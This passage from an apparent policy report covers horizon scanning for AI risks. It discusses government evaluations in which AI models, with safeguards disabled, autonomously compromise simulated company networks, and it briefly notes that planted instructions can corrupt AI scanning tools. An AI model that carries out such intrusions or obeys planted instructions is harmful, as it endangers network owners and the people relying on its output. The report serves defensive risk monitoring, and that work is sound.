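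The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases from news reports. It separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Hazards are more useful for early warning. For example, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, during security tests, AI models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got through to real systems. A database that recorded only injuries and losses might omit these cases. Counts of news stories also rise when journalists take more interest in AI, so a team learns more from new kinds of cases than from the total.

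Threat reports come from agencies that learn of attacks when victims report them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Foreign governments have to take much of a judgement like this on trust, because the NCSC can't publish all its evidence.

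Local observers are often the first to notice a problem. Miles and colleagues recall that the earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan, while the authorities were failing to acknowledge the problem. But local observers see effects rather than causes. A bank clerk who hears five customers describe the same kind of phone call may not know that a machine produced the voice.

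### Cyber capability from April to December 2026

Testers, companies and security agencies all published evidence on computer hacking within a few months, which shows how these sources can be used together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, builds simulated company networks and directs models to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole of a small, weakly defended network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model started with access to the network, and nobody was actively defending the network. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

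Epoch AI's review of the public evidence reports that sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating argued, among other things, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. The test results show only that Anthropic's model was not unique. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because a quiet few months may reflect safeguards or attackers' habits rather than the limits of the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's own interpretation that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

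On 13 May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the weak network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second network that no model had finished before. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the weak network could be luck, but the result on the second network is less likely to be. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also showed that some of its tests were becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a separate test set on every attempt, so the institute could not measure the limit of its ability.

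The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier networks contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had none that the builders knew of. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers had worked out how an attacker might get in and planned against it.

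On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence even from a small test, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20.

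The conditions matter as much as the score. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching it and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, though no login details.
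- The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users.

The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-guarded company. The institute also calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models may be able to do more.

The December results are a better guide to the speed of progress than a comparison between April and December, because the two tests used different networks and the institute cannot quantify how much harder the second one is. In the December test, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, unveiled two months later in September, succeeded every time on the same network. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

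### What a scanner could have reported, and when

| Date in 2026 | New evidence | What a scanning body could have told governments |
|---|---|---|
| April | One model takes over a weakly defended network | AI can attack poorly protected organisations once it has access; nobody knows about well-protected ones |
| 13 May | A newer version of the same model does better; a second company's model has also beaten the weak network | The ability is spreading, and it can grow between official releases |
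| 3 September | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating | A developer says its model can break into hardened systems; independent tests are urgent |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September | Criminals are using AI now, mostly against familiar weaknesses |
| 1 December | Two models beat the hardened network | A government tester supports the September rating, without active defenders |

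The September row is the most important. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), OpenAI's "Critical" rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. An outside evaluator's results were consistent with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on challenges labelled "hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category. A body that issued a provisional notice in September, marked as based mainly on the developer's claims, would have given hospitals and tax offices most of the autumn to prepare. Waiting for the British institute's confirmation would have taken 89 days.

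Evidence of actual attacks came late. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said a marked rise had begun in September, but it was referring to AI-assisted attacks rather than exploitation of the newly found flaws.

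*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers relied largely on freely available attack software, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The rise is therefore not proof that the spring tests had come true, because those tests measured what the best models could do, while the criminals used whatever they had to hand. A scanning body should report test results and incidents separately. Otherwise a government that has fixed the weaknesses criminals used in November may conclude that it is safe from the best models.

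### How AI tools help with scanning

AI also helps people read through reports. In 2018 a team at the UK's public health agency spent half of each day searching nearly 100 websites for rumours of disease. The agency has since used language models to scan news reports, remove duplicates and record which illness appeared, where and when. The reports come from GDELT, a news database that covers more than 100 languages.

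The same method would work for AI risks. Suppose fraudsters in Ghana clone the voice of a farming cooperative's treasurer and ask members for money. A tool could handle the reports in five steps:

1. It collects news, research papers, company pages and public posts, and translates them into a common language while keeping the originals.
2. It removes duplicates. Forty articles may repeat one agency story, and the tool files them as one case. If it wrongly merges a similar fraud in Togo with the first, the evidence of spread disappears, so the place and date should match before it merges anything.
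3. It clusters the cases by meaning, so that a "fake call" in one article and an "AI scam" in another end up together. Items that fit no cluster go on a separate list, because a new danger often has no cluster yet.
4. It summarises each case: what happened, where, when, what AI contributed and how reliable the source is. It needs permission to answer "unknown", since language models sometimes invent missing details.
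5. A person opens the original, calls someone in Ghana if the case looks important, and decides whether to keep it.

In the last step, reviewers should also read some of the cases the tool rejected. Suppose the tool reduces 10,000 items a week to 2,000 separate cases and flags 100 of them. Reviewers read those 100 and a random tenth of the 1,900 rejects. If they find two good signals among the 190 rejects they read, the tool is probably missing about 20 a week. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few signals, but without the sample the team would have no estimate. Reviewers also need to watch for tampering, because anyone who knows that the tool reads public posts can flood it with false ones or plant instructions for it.

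The Brazilian health institute Fiocruz coordinates VigIA, an infectious disease project that includes British researchers and has explored the use of AI at each stage of scanning. Miles and colleagues describe small trials in which a chatbot was asked for early signs of an outbreak and gave a sensible list that included drug sales and school absences. When asked what might predict the spread of a disease beyond the first outbreak, it gave practically the same list, although travel and crowding matter more at that stage. These trials used chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably do better. The review doesn't measure how many real signals AI finds or misses.

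In another trial, the project asked a chatbot how a panel of experts would vote on the likely cause of future pandemics. The chatbot predicted a substantial minority of votes for bacteria, but the real Brazilian panel overwhelmingly chose viruses. Miles and colleagues suggest using such differences to start a discussion and counter groupthink. That seems reasonable as long as nobody counts the simulated experts as participants. A body that has trouble recruiting people from Central Asia, for example, might be tempted to use a chatbot's answers as a substitute for their views.

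The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports their mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60% of those users applied it to horizon scanning. The benefit they named most often was saving time. Their most common complaint, at 30%, was unreliable or shallow output, and 10% mentioned bias or narrow data, including dependence on English-language and Western material. Several also thought that AI trained on existing knowledge struggles with improbable events, which are much of what horizon scanners look for.

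The respondents came from the organisers' own networks and a network in Dubai, so they are probably keener on new methods than most civil servants. The survey also collected opinions and did not check whether teams with AI found anything sooner. Only 53% of public-sector respondents felt they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% in the private sector. If that gap lasts, governments will depend on companies to scan for dangers that those companies may create.

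*UN Global Horizon Scanning for Governance and Social Development* (2025), a report by the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), describes a chatbot the UN has built to analyse the results of scanning across the UN system. Its launch was planned for December 2025. A three-dimensional map shows users the path from a question to its answer. The chatbot should help staff in one agency find what another already knows. The UN's peacekeeping department, for instance, complained that it collected more signals than it could make sense of and needed specialists from elsewhere to notice the ones outside its field.

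But UN DESA trained the tool only on UN publications. This excludes a lot of unreliable material, but also any signal that no UN office has yet written about. The peacekeeping department found that its own scanning produced similar results to the tool's, which is reassuring only if the tool wasn't trained on the same reports. For AI security risks, the tool would work better for looking up what the UN already knows than for early warning.

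### Languages the tools handle badly

A tool that covers 100 languages may still misunderstand a page it collects in Hausa. Many warnings also spread through voice messages or local radio, which a news database may never include. Worse, analysts can't see these gaps, because a week without warnings in a language looks the same whether nothing happened or the tool failed.

A scanning body can measure how well its tool works in each language. Native speakers collect 100 local reports that they consider relevant, and the team counts how many the tool flags. If it flags 90 in English and 40 in Hausa, and each event produces three separate reports, the tool would miss all three for about one in 1,000 events in English and about one in five in Hausa. The true figures would be worse, because this calculation treats misses as independent and in practice they tend to cluster. The body can then pay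 people to read the languages in which the tool does worst. A regional scanning centre is the natural employer, and its staff would also know which local radio stations to monitor.

### Secret work by companies and armies

The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November because OpenAI gave it access before release. Everyone else waited for the results until 1 December, two weeks after the launch. Delays can be longer. In February the institute estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, not every eight months as it had estimated the previous November. It published the new figure in May, after Mythos Preview had exceeded the trend.

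A country without such an institute can ask one for early notice. A one-sentence warning that an upcoming model is much better at attacking networks would be enough for the country to bring forward a planned security update, even without the test files. The institute would need the developer's consent and may fear leaks, so the country is more likely to get notice through an agreement made in advance than by asking during a crisis.

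Outsiders can also watch for side effects, such as changes in the number of software flaws being fixed. The NCSC's head said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that developers of the Linux operating system's core had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Anyone with an internet connection can count such fixes. The counts don't show which model found the flaws or who else has found them, but a sudden jump is a good reason to try to find out.

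Military work leaves fewer traces. Budgets, calls for tenders, export records and drone wreckage help a little, and investigators in countries at war often see the wreckage first. The UN AI Panel may not study most of this, so UNIDIR should. Some programmes will still stay hidden. Each scan should list the subjects on which the team had no access, so that readers do not mistake a lack of information for a lack of risk.

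### Harms in places with no reporting system

If a clinic in rural Chad receives forged medical advice, the case may go unrecorded because no office collects such complaints. Even where a system exists, reports can be slow. Miles and colleagues attribute most delays in official health data to fact-checking and bureaucracy, and some to political interference.

Building a national reporting office takes years. In the meantime, a scanning body can go to people who see harm in their ordinary work, such as mobile-money agents, nurses, customs officers and teachers. It could pay 20 of them in each of ten countries to answer the same three questions every month. Because the group stays the same, a rise in the cases it reports is better evidence of growing harm than a rise in voluntary complaints, which may only mean that more people have heard of the complaints line. The group would be too small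 to detect rare events or measure how common a harm is.

Observers may also be punished for reporting. A nurse who reports that officials are using AI to track patients may lose her job or worse. The body should store names separately from reports, let people report through an organisation they trust, and never tell a government which of its citizens made a report. Anonymous reports are harder to check, so the team should look for a second source before acting on one.

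### When publishing a signal could help an attacker

The cyber results were fairly easy to publish safely. A scanning body could pass on the success rates, costs and test conditions without describing how the models got in. This would help attackers somewhat by showing that an attempt was worth making, but OpenAI had already said so in September, and defenders gained more. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared alongside the test results, and basic precautions, such as installing updates and controlling access, help every defender and hardly any attackers.

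Disclosure can work differently in biology, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software update. Suppose a team discovers that a freely available design tool gives unusually good answers to a dangerous question. Publishing the tool's name would help attackers find it while giving health ministries little they could use. The team should inform the developer and the companies that make DNA to order, and publish only the general finding that some tools lack safeguards.

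A workable rule is to include a detail only if it lets defenders do something they couldn't do with a vaguer notice. The team shares such details with those defenders first and publishes them later. Software researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the delay for these models should instead depend on how long defenders need to prepare.

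If full warnings go only to states with strong intelligence services, the others will hear last, although many of them have the weakest defences. But sending full warnings to every state makes a leak likely. If each contact has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 86% with one contact in each of the UN's 193 member states, compared with 18% with 20 contacts. Dangerous details therefore have to stay with a small group, and the notice sent to all states on the same day has to be useful without them. For example, it could include advice for every central bank to stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity, without explaining which system can imitate it or how.

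The small group needs members from several regions, including countries without frontier AI, because developers and their home governments have reasons to keep embarrassing findings quiet. It should decide within a few days, write down its reasons and give every restriction an end date. On that date, the group would have to publish the detail or explain to member states why it is still dangerous.

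## Rating and ranking the signals with an expert panel

Even after removing duplicates and weak reports, a scanning body will have more signals than it can investigate, so someone has to decide which come first. If a dozen experts discuss the signals until they agree, the most talkative can have too much influence. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) cites studies in which the person who talked most had a strong influence on the group's opinion, although success in influencing the group was not significantly related to competence. Committees also get distracted by irrelevant material, and pressure to agree encourages compromise. On an international panel, the people who talk most will often be those working in their first language.

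### The Delphi method

RAND researchers designed the Delphi method to keep the advantages of a group while reducing these problems. In an invented example, 12 panellists estimate how many months it will take open-weight models to match a closed model that can break into well-defended networks.

1. Each panellist answers privately, in writing.
2. The organisers report the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, without names. Here the median is ten months and the range is seven to 14.
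3. Panellists may change their answers. The organisers ask anyone still far from the median to explain why. One panellist says three months, because a developer has already promised to release a similar model.
4. The organisers circulate that explanation anonymously, collect counter-arguments and ask everyone again.
5. After the last round, the organisers report the median and the remaining spread.

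Anonymity protects the panel from dominant members, and the organisers' summaries filter out irrelevant material. The result is a median, so nobody has to agree with the others. However, only dissenters have to justify their answers, and a busy panellist can avoid that work by moving towards the median. A security panel should therefore also ask a few panellists whose answers are near the median to explain them.

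Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge and that, where the organisers could check the answers, the median moved towards the truth more often than not. But convergence alone is weak evidence that feedback helps. In one experiment, 23 people received feedback between two rounds of factual questions, while 11 others were only told to think again. The two groups converged by similar amounts and were about equally accurate, which suggests that much of the benefit came from thinking twice.

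In another experiment, ten graduate students answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others through structured discussion. The questionnaires were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The discussion groups would have done better to use the median of the private guesses their members made before talking. The questionnaire answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, perhaps because people were tired. These were small experiments on questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to ranking AI dangers, but they give little reason to run more than two or three rounds.

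*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks in three rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. They expected the most severe harm over five years from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%.

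Dangerous capabilities and competition both averaged 3.49 out of 5 for severity. Their estimated chances of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%, but the margins of error overlap, so their order at the top of the ranking is uncertain. A scanning body should treat them as equally urgent.

The percentages need even more caution. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks are not independent, and some overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and a $100 billion loss is very different from a million deaths. In their summary of the scale, "severe" losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start above $100 billion,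 so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no obvious category for it. The study is more useful for choosing what to investigate than for predicting how often disasters will happen.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion to the private rounds and asks experts how uncertain they are. Suppose a panel wants to know how many countries will have, by the end of 2028, a public institute that tests frontier models.

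1. **Investigate.** Each expert looks for evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number and a best estimate, then states how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. One expert might answer 12, 40 and 20, with 70% confidence.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see everyone's answers and compare their reasons. They may discover that some of them counted university laboratories and others did not.
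3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst adjusts the ranges to the same level of confidence and averages the answers.

Thinking about the extremes before the best estimate helps reduce overconfidence. The discussion exposes misunderstandings, and the private second answer protects people who still disagree. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes combining judgements through discussion from combining them by calculation. In IDEA, the experts share information through discussion but the analyst combines their judgements, so they do not need to reach a consensus.

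*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many destructive starfish divers would find at one site. The researchers divided 76 people into eight groups and later compared their answers with real measurements. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

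Averaging probably improved the groups' estimates more than discussion did. When a group's estimate changed after discussion, it typically improved only 52% of the time. But discussion did help correct some large errors by individuals who had misread a question.

The same test gives reasons not to fill a panel only with famous experts. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. Combining all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than combining those of an average group of five to nine. A scanning body may still want a larger panel to cover more regions and subjects, but it should not expect better estimates from size alone. These results also come from questions about reef conditions, which scientists measure regularly, while many AI dangers have no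 such record.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) adapts the protocol for clinical trials of rare diseases, where evidence is also scarce and experts live far apart. It recommends live video meetings, which cost less than travel and hold people's attention better than email. It suggests a practice question, such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow, and advises organisers to record why experts decline.

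Preparation takes an estimated two weeks to four months, and the exercise takes another two to six weeks. That is manageable for an annual ranking but too slow for an urgent alert. Participants also need a common language. A written Delphi exercise is easier to translate, so it may suit a panel whose members would struggle in a fast English discussion.

### The conservation scan and its bioengineering version

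IDEA works best for questions with a measurable answer. A scanning body also has to compare very different things, such as a new protein-design tool and a rise in voice fraud. Conservation researchers have ranked mixed lists of this kind every year since 2009. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the latest exercise:

1. Each of the 26 participants submitted two to five little-known issues that might matter within five to ten years. They consulted about 700 people and collected 96 issues.
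2. The organisers removed six issues that were outside the scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.
3. Participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. They received the list in one of three orders so that the same issues would not always come last, when scorers were tired.
4. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and chose 35 issues for discussion. They set aside issues that more than 55% of participants had heard of, but participants could ask to keep one of these or to rescue an issue with a low rank.
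5. Each participant researched four or five issues that other people had submitted.
6. At a workshop, the participants discussed each issue and privately scored it again. The 15 issues with the best median ranks formed the final list.

Scoring in private reduces the influence of senior colleagues, and when panellists research someone else's issue, its proposer is no longer the only person who understands it. Consulting widely also helped, because people outside the panel supplied five of the final 15 issues, including the danger to wildlife from the fibre-optic cables that military drones leave behind. But the consultation was heavily weighted towards rich countries. Sutherland and colleagues say only that more than 10% of the people consulted came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

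Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, adapted this procedure with elements of IDEA. Their 38 participants produced 83 issues and took 41 to a workshop. To prevent generous scorers from having too much influence, the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that person's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely a participant's scores vary. Suppose it is 100 for each of two participants, but the first gives an average score of 300 and the second 700. A score of 450 from the first and 850 from the second both become 1.5, because each is 1.5 standard deviations above that participant's average.

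The organisers also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine proposals reached the shortlist, compared with about half of all issues. The organisers secretly asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue in depth, and its proposer could speak only after three other people had spoken. These measures protect a panel against groupthink and against proposers who are good at promoting their own ideas.

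Of the 20 issues on the final list, 11 had been outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues take this change as evidence that discussion changed people's minds, and it probably did. But 13 of the 38 participants did not attend the workshop, so some of the change may have come from their absence. Those absent included the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, so a panel can become less international between the first round of scoring and the last.

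An AI security scan would do better with two lists, one of new dangers and one of known dangers that are getting worse, than with the novelty rule. Most experts had heard of AI-assisted hacking long before the British test results of April 2026. A panel that excluded well-known issues might have dropped the subject just as it became more urgent.

Kemp and colleagues considered separate scores for likelihood, impact and novelty but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. For security, separate scores seem worth the effort, at least for the shortlist. With a single score, an unlikely catastrophe and a common nuisance could be rated the same, although governments would need to respond to them very differently.

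### Large surveys

A workshop of 25 or 30 people leaves out most of the world. UN bodies have used surveys to reach more people, but they learn much less from each person this way.

The 192 contributors to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2026 scan included experts from 11 scientific networks affiliated with the Board. The Global Young Academy's *SAB 2026 Horizon Survey* notice invited people to fill in a ten-minute form and share the link. The scan looked 12 months and five years ahead. Its main finding on AI was that governments, hospitals and researchers are making AI part of their basic infrastructure, after previously using it as a set of separate tools. The main concerns included slow regulation, unequal access, opaque systems and the misuse of data.

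Those findings can help UN leaders decide which subjects need attention. According to the United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), the UN's senior managers saw a presentation of the previous year's scan in April 2025. But the key messages of the 2026 scan do not rank particular security threats or compare regions, so a reader cannot tell whether scientists in Nairobi and Zurich worried about the same things.

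Ten minutes is also very little time to consider new evidence. If all 192 contributors spent that long on the form, they spent 32 hours on it in total. The 25 participants in the bioengineering workshop spent about ten minutes on each of its 41 issues, or about 170 hours between them, not counting preparation.

The UN Global Risk Report (United Nations, 2024) used a much larger survey. It collected 1,786 responses between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111, from people in 136 countries. Respondents included government representatives, risk specialists, companies and civil society groups. They rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 for how likely each was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and, separately, for how severe the harm would be.

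"AI and frontier tech" came 17th, with a combined score for likelihood and severity of 31.0. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and large-scale war came tenth with 32.6, only 1.6 points above AI. But 42% of respondents expected AI to cause significant harm to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, a higher share than for any other risk in that period.

The regional results also differ from the global ranking. AI was among the top ten risks in only two regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. These regions supplied 90 and 71 of the 1,111 respondents, while Europe and Northern America supplied 514. A government that read only the global list would miss the difference. But the two regional samples are small, and the survey did not establish why respondents there were more worried about AI.

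The survey's questions limit what it can show. The AI category covered inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so a respondent worried about unfair hiring software and another worried about autonomous weapons would have rated the same item. Respondents also worked from a fixed list of risks, which makes it hard to discover dangers the organisers had not considered.

For questions about how well international institutions were prepared, each respondent received only five of the 28 risks, chosen at random. Each risk therefore has at most about 200 answers, including only about 13 from North Africa and Western Asia, which is too few to compare regions usefully.

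Survey results can also go out of date. IISD, a research institute that follows UN policy, reports that the UN released the Global Risk Report in July 2025, more than a year after the survey closed. The UN promised a second edition by December 2026.

A scanning body should use surveys to find signals and reveal regional differences, then have a panel examine them. The questionnaire should include an open question, such as "What have you seen in the past six months that worries you?" Organisers could then ask anyone who gave an unusual answer for their evidence.

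### How a median can hide a regional warning

The method a panel uses to combine its members' rankings can determine whether a regional concern is kept. In an invented example, 12 panellists rank a list of issues that includes AI-assisted fraud against mobile-money users. An issue stays on the list only if its combined rank is ten or better.

Eight panellists from rich countries rank an issue 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16 and 17. Four panellists from other countries rank it 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median of all 12 ranks is 14, so the panel drops the issue.

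The organisers could instead calculate a median for each group and give the groups equal weight. The group medians are 15 and 2.5, and their mean is 8.75, so the issue stays.

The pooled median is less neutral than it may look. In this case, it would still have been 14 if all four panellists from elsewhere had ranked the issue 12th, so it does not reflect how strongly the minority feels. The result also depends on whom the organisers invited. With six panellists from each group and a similar split, the pooled median would be around nine, and the issue would stay.

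Equal weighting also has problems, because it gives each panellist in the smaller group twice as much influence as each one in the larger group. If the smaller group had only one member, that person would control half the result. Equal weighting can also remove a danger that most of the panel considers important. In a second invented example, the eight rank a flaw in power station software 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the four rank it 13, 14, 14 and 15.

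| Issue | Median of the eight | Median of the four | Pooled median | Mean of the group medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-money fraud | 15 | 2.5 | 14, dropped | 8.75, kept |
| Power-station software | 8 | 14 | 8.5, kept | 11, dropped |

Whether extra weight is fair depends on why the groups disagree. If they disagree about how much harm fraud would do in their own countries, both may be right, and there is a good case for giving each group an equal say. Otherwise, one group's losses would count for more just because it had more seats. But if they disagree about whether a model can imitate a voice in Hausa, a test can settle the question, and nobody's answer should count for more because of where they live.

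How to group the panellists is also debatable. An "elsewhere" group could include a banker from Brazil, a police officer from Bangladesh and a nurse from Chad, who may have little in common. Organisers could change the outcome by choosing the groups after seeing the scores, so they should set them beforehand. Panellists who know the formula could also exaggerate their rankings to save a favourite issue.

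Even when weighting keeps the right issue on the list, the average can mislead. Mobile-money fraud came ninth overall, although no panellist ranked it near ninth. The panel's report should therefore give the median rank from each of the two groups, because a government in East Africa needs to know that some members considered the danger urgent, even if most did not.

### Guaranteed discussion for regional concerns

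A fairer alternative is to guarantee that some issues from each region are discussed, without changing the weight of anyone's vote. Any issue that a region's panellists rank among their top five would go to the workshop, with a limit of two per region. All panellists would then score these issues again, with equal votes. The conservation scan is a partial precedent because participants can ask to discuss an issue that would otherwise be dropped.

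With the UN's five regional groups, this rule would add at most ten issues, which would take 100 minutes at ten minutes each. The limit would discourage regions from using the guarantee for every favourite subject. A short written case with evidence would help the rest of the panel prepare.

In the mobile-money example, the four supporters could explain how the fraud works and show complaints from several countries. If they persuaded just three of the other eight panel members to rank the issue ninth or higher, its pooled median would be nine or better. It would then stay on the list because the panel had considered the evidence, without any adjustment to the votes.

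If the others remained unconvinced, the issue would not make the global list, but the scanning body could still publish it on a regional list and send it to the governments concerned. Countries can also run their own scans. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, 14 professionals chose ten issues that mattered to the country.

The guarantee also works only if the people who raised the issue can take part. If they cannot travel, they should be able to join by video or submit their case in their own language for translation. If none of them can take part on the day, the panel should postpone that issue rather than vote without them.

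## Using scenarios and exercises to test what the risks would mean

A ranked list shows governments which dangers worry experts most, but not what they would have to do about them. A health minister who reads that AI-assisted hacking ranked second still has to decide whether to print paper forms, hire engineers or sign an agreement with a neighbouring country. Scenarios and exercises let officials try out such decisions in an imagined crisis before they face a real one.

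### From uncertain drivers to a choice of policy

A scenario team usually starts by listing drivers, the forces that will shape the subject, and rating how important and how uncertain each one is. Important drivers that are fairly predictable, such as population growth, go into every scenario. The scenarios differ on the important drivers that are uncertain. The team combines the possible outcomes of those drivers, discards contradictory combinations and writes a story for each one it keeps. It then checks how each policy would perform in every story.

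In an invented example, a small country wants to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted hacking until 2030. Its team picks two uncertainties: whether anyone can download the models that are best at hacking, and whether foreign institutes that test such models share their results.

| Option | Downloadable models, shared results | Downloadable models, secret results | Closed models, shared results | Closed models, secret results |
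|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise running hospitals on paper for a week | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Set up an office to act on foreign test results | Helps | Useless | Helps | Useless |
| Pay for a closed model that finds software flaws | Little better than free models | Little better than free models | Helps | Helps |

The paper drill works in all four futures, so the country can start on it now. The office may still be a good idea, but it depends on something the country doesn't control, so the government should get an institute to sign an agreement before it hires staff.

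Some teams use ready-made patterns and skip the combining step. The UN Global Risk Report used four, ranging from breakdown to breakthrough, according to the United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology*.

### Working backwards and playing roles

A team can also start from the future it wants and work backwards. In 2015, the futurist Jamais Cascio and N Square, a nuclear security collaborative, wrote five scenarios for *Crossroads* about how the world could eliminate nuclear weapons by 2045. According to the OECD (2024), its expert group on AI futures described desirable futures and looked for paths to them, and did the same for undesirable futures in order to avoid them.

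Suppose African governments want a regional institute to be testing frontier models before release by 2032. Developers would have to agree to give it access by 2031, and staff might need two years of training before that, so funding would have to arrive by 2029. Working backwards in this way gives the governments a first deadline. It doesn't cover what to do if developers refuse, which the governments could explore with ordinary scenarios.

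People may also disagree about which future they want. *The Geopolitical Lens*, a report by GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, acknowledges this problem but argues that people generally agree war is undesirable. Agreement on AI may be harder to reach because a police chief and an opposition activist, for example, can want opposite things from facial recognition.

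In a role-play exercise, people act out a crisis instead of discussing it. To rehearse a border crisis set off by a forged recording of a presidential order, organisers could divide officials into two governments, play the recording to both and release new information every ten minutes. In a discussion, everyone would probably agree that the two governments should phone each other, but players who have to make the call may discover that nobody on duty has the number, or that the person who answers can't speak for the president. Observers write down each failure, and afterwards the group names someone to fix it.

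Players may behave differently than they would in a real crisis because they know that nobody will die. One confident general can also decide the outcome of a single run, so organisers should repeat the exercise with several teams. They should also choose carefully who plays each country, because a French diplomat playing Chad can only show how French officials think Chad would act.

Exercises can reveal gaps that then go largely unfixed. In 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. They concluded in their report that the country's plans were not sufficient for such a pandemic, but the government had not acted on many of the lessons by the time COVID-19 arrived.

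### UNIDIR's five worlds of 2045

UNIDIR has published nearly every step of a scenario project on international security in 2045, the UN's hundredth year. Grand-Clément (2024), in *International Security in 2045*, describes how the institute built the scenarios between September 2022 and March 2023:

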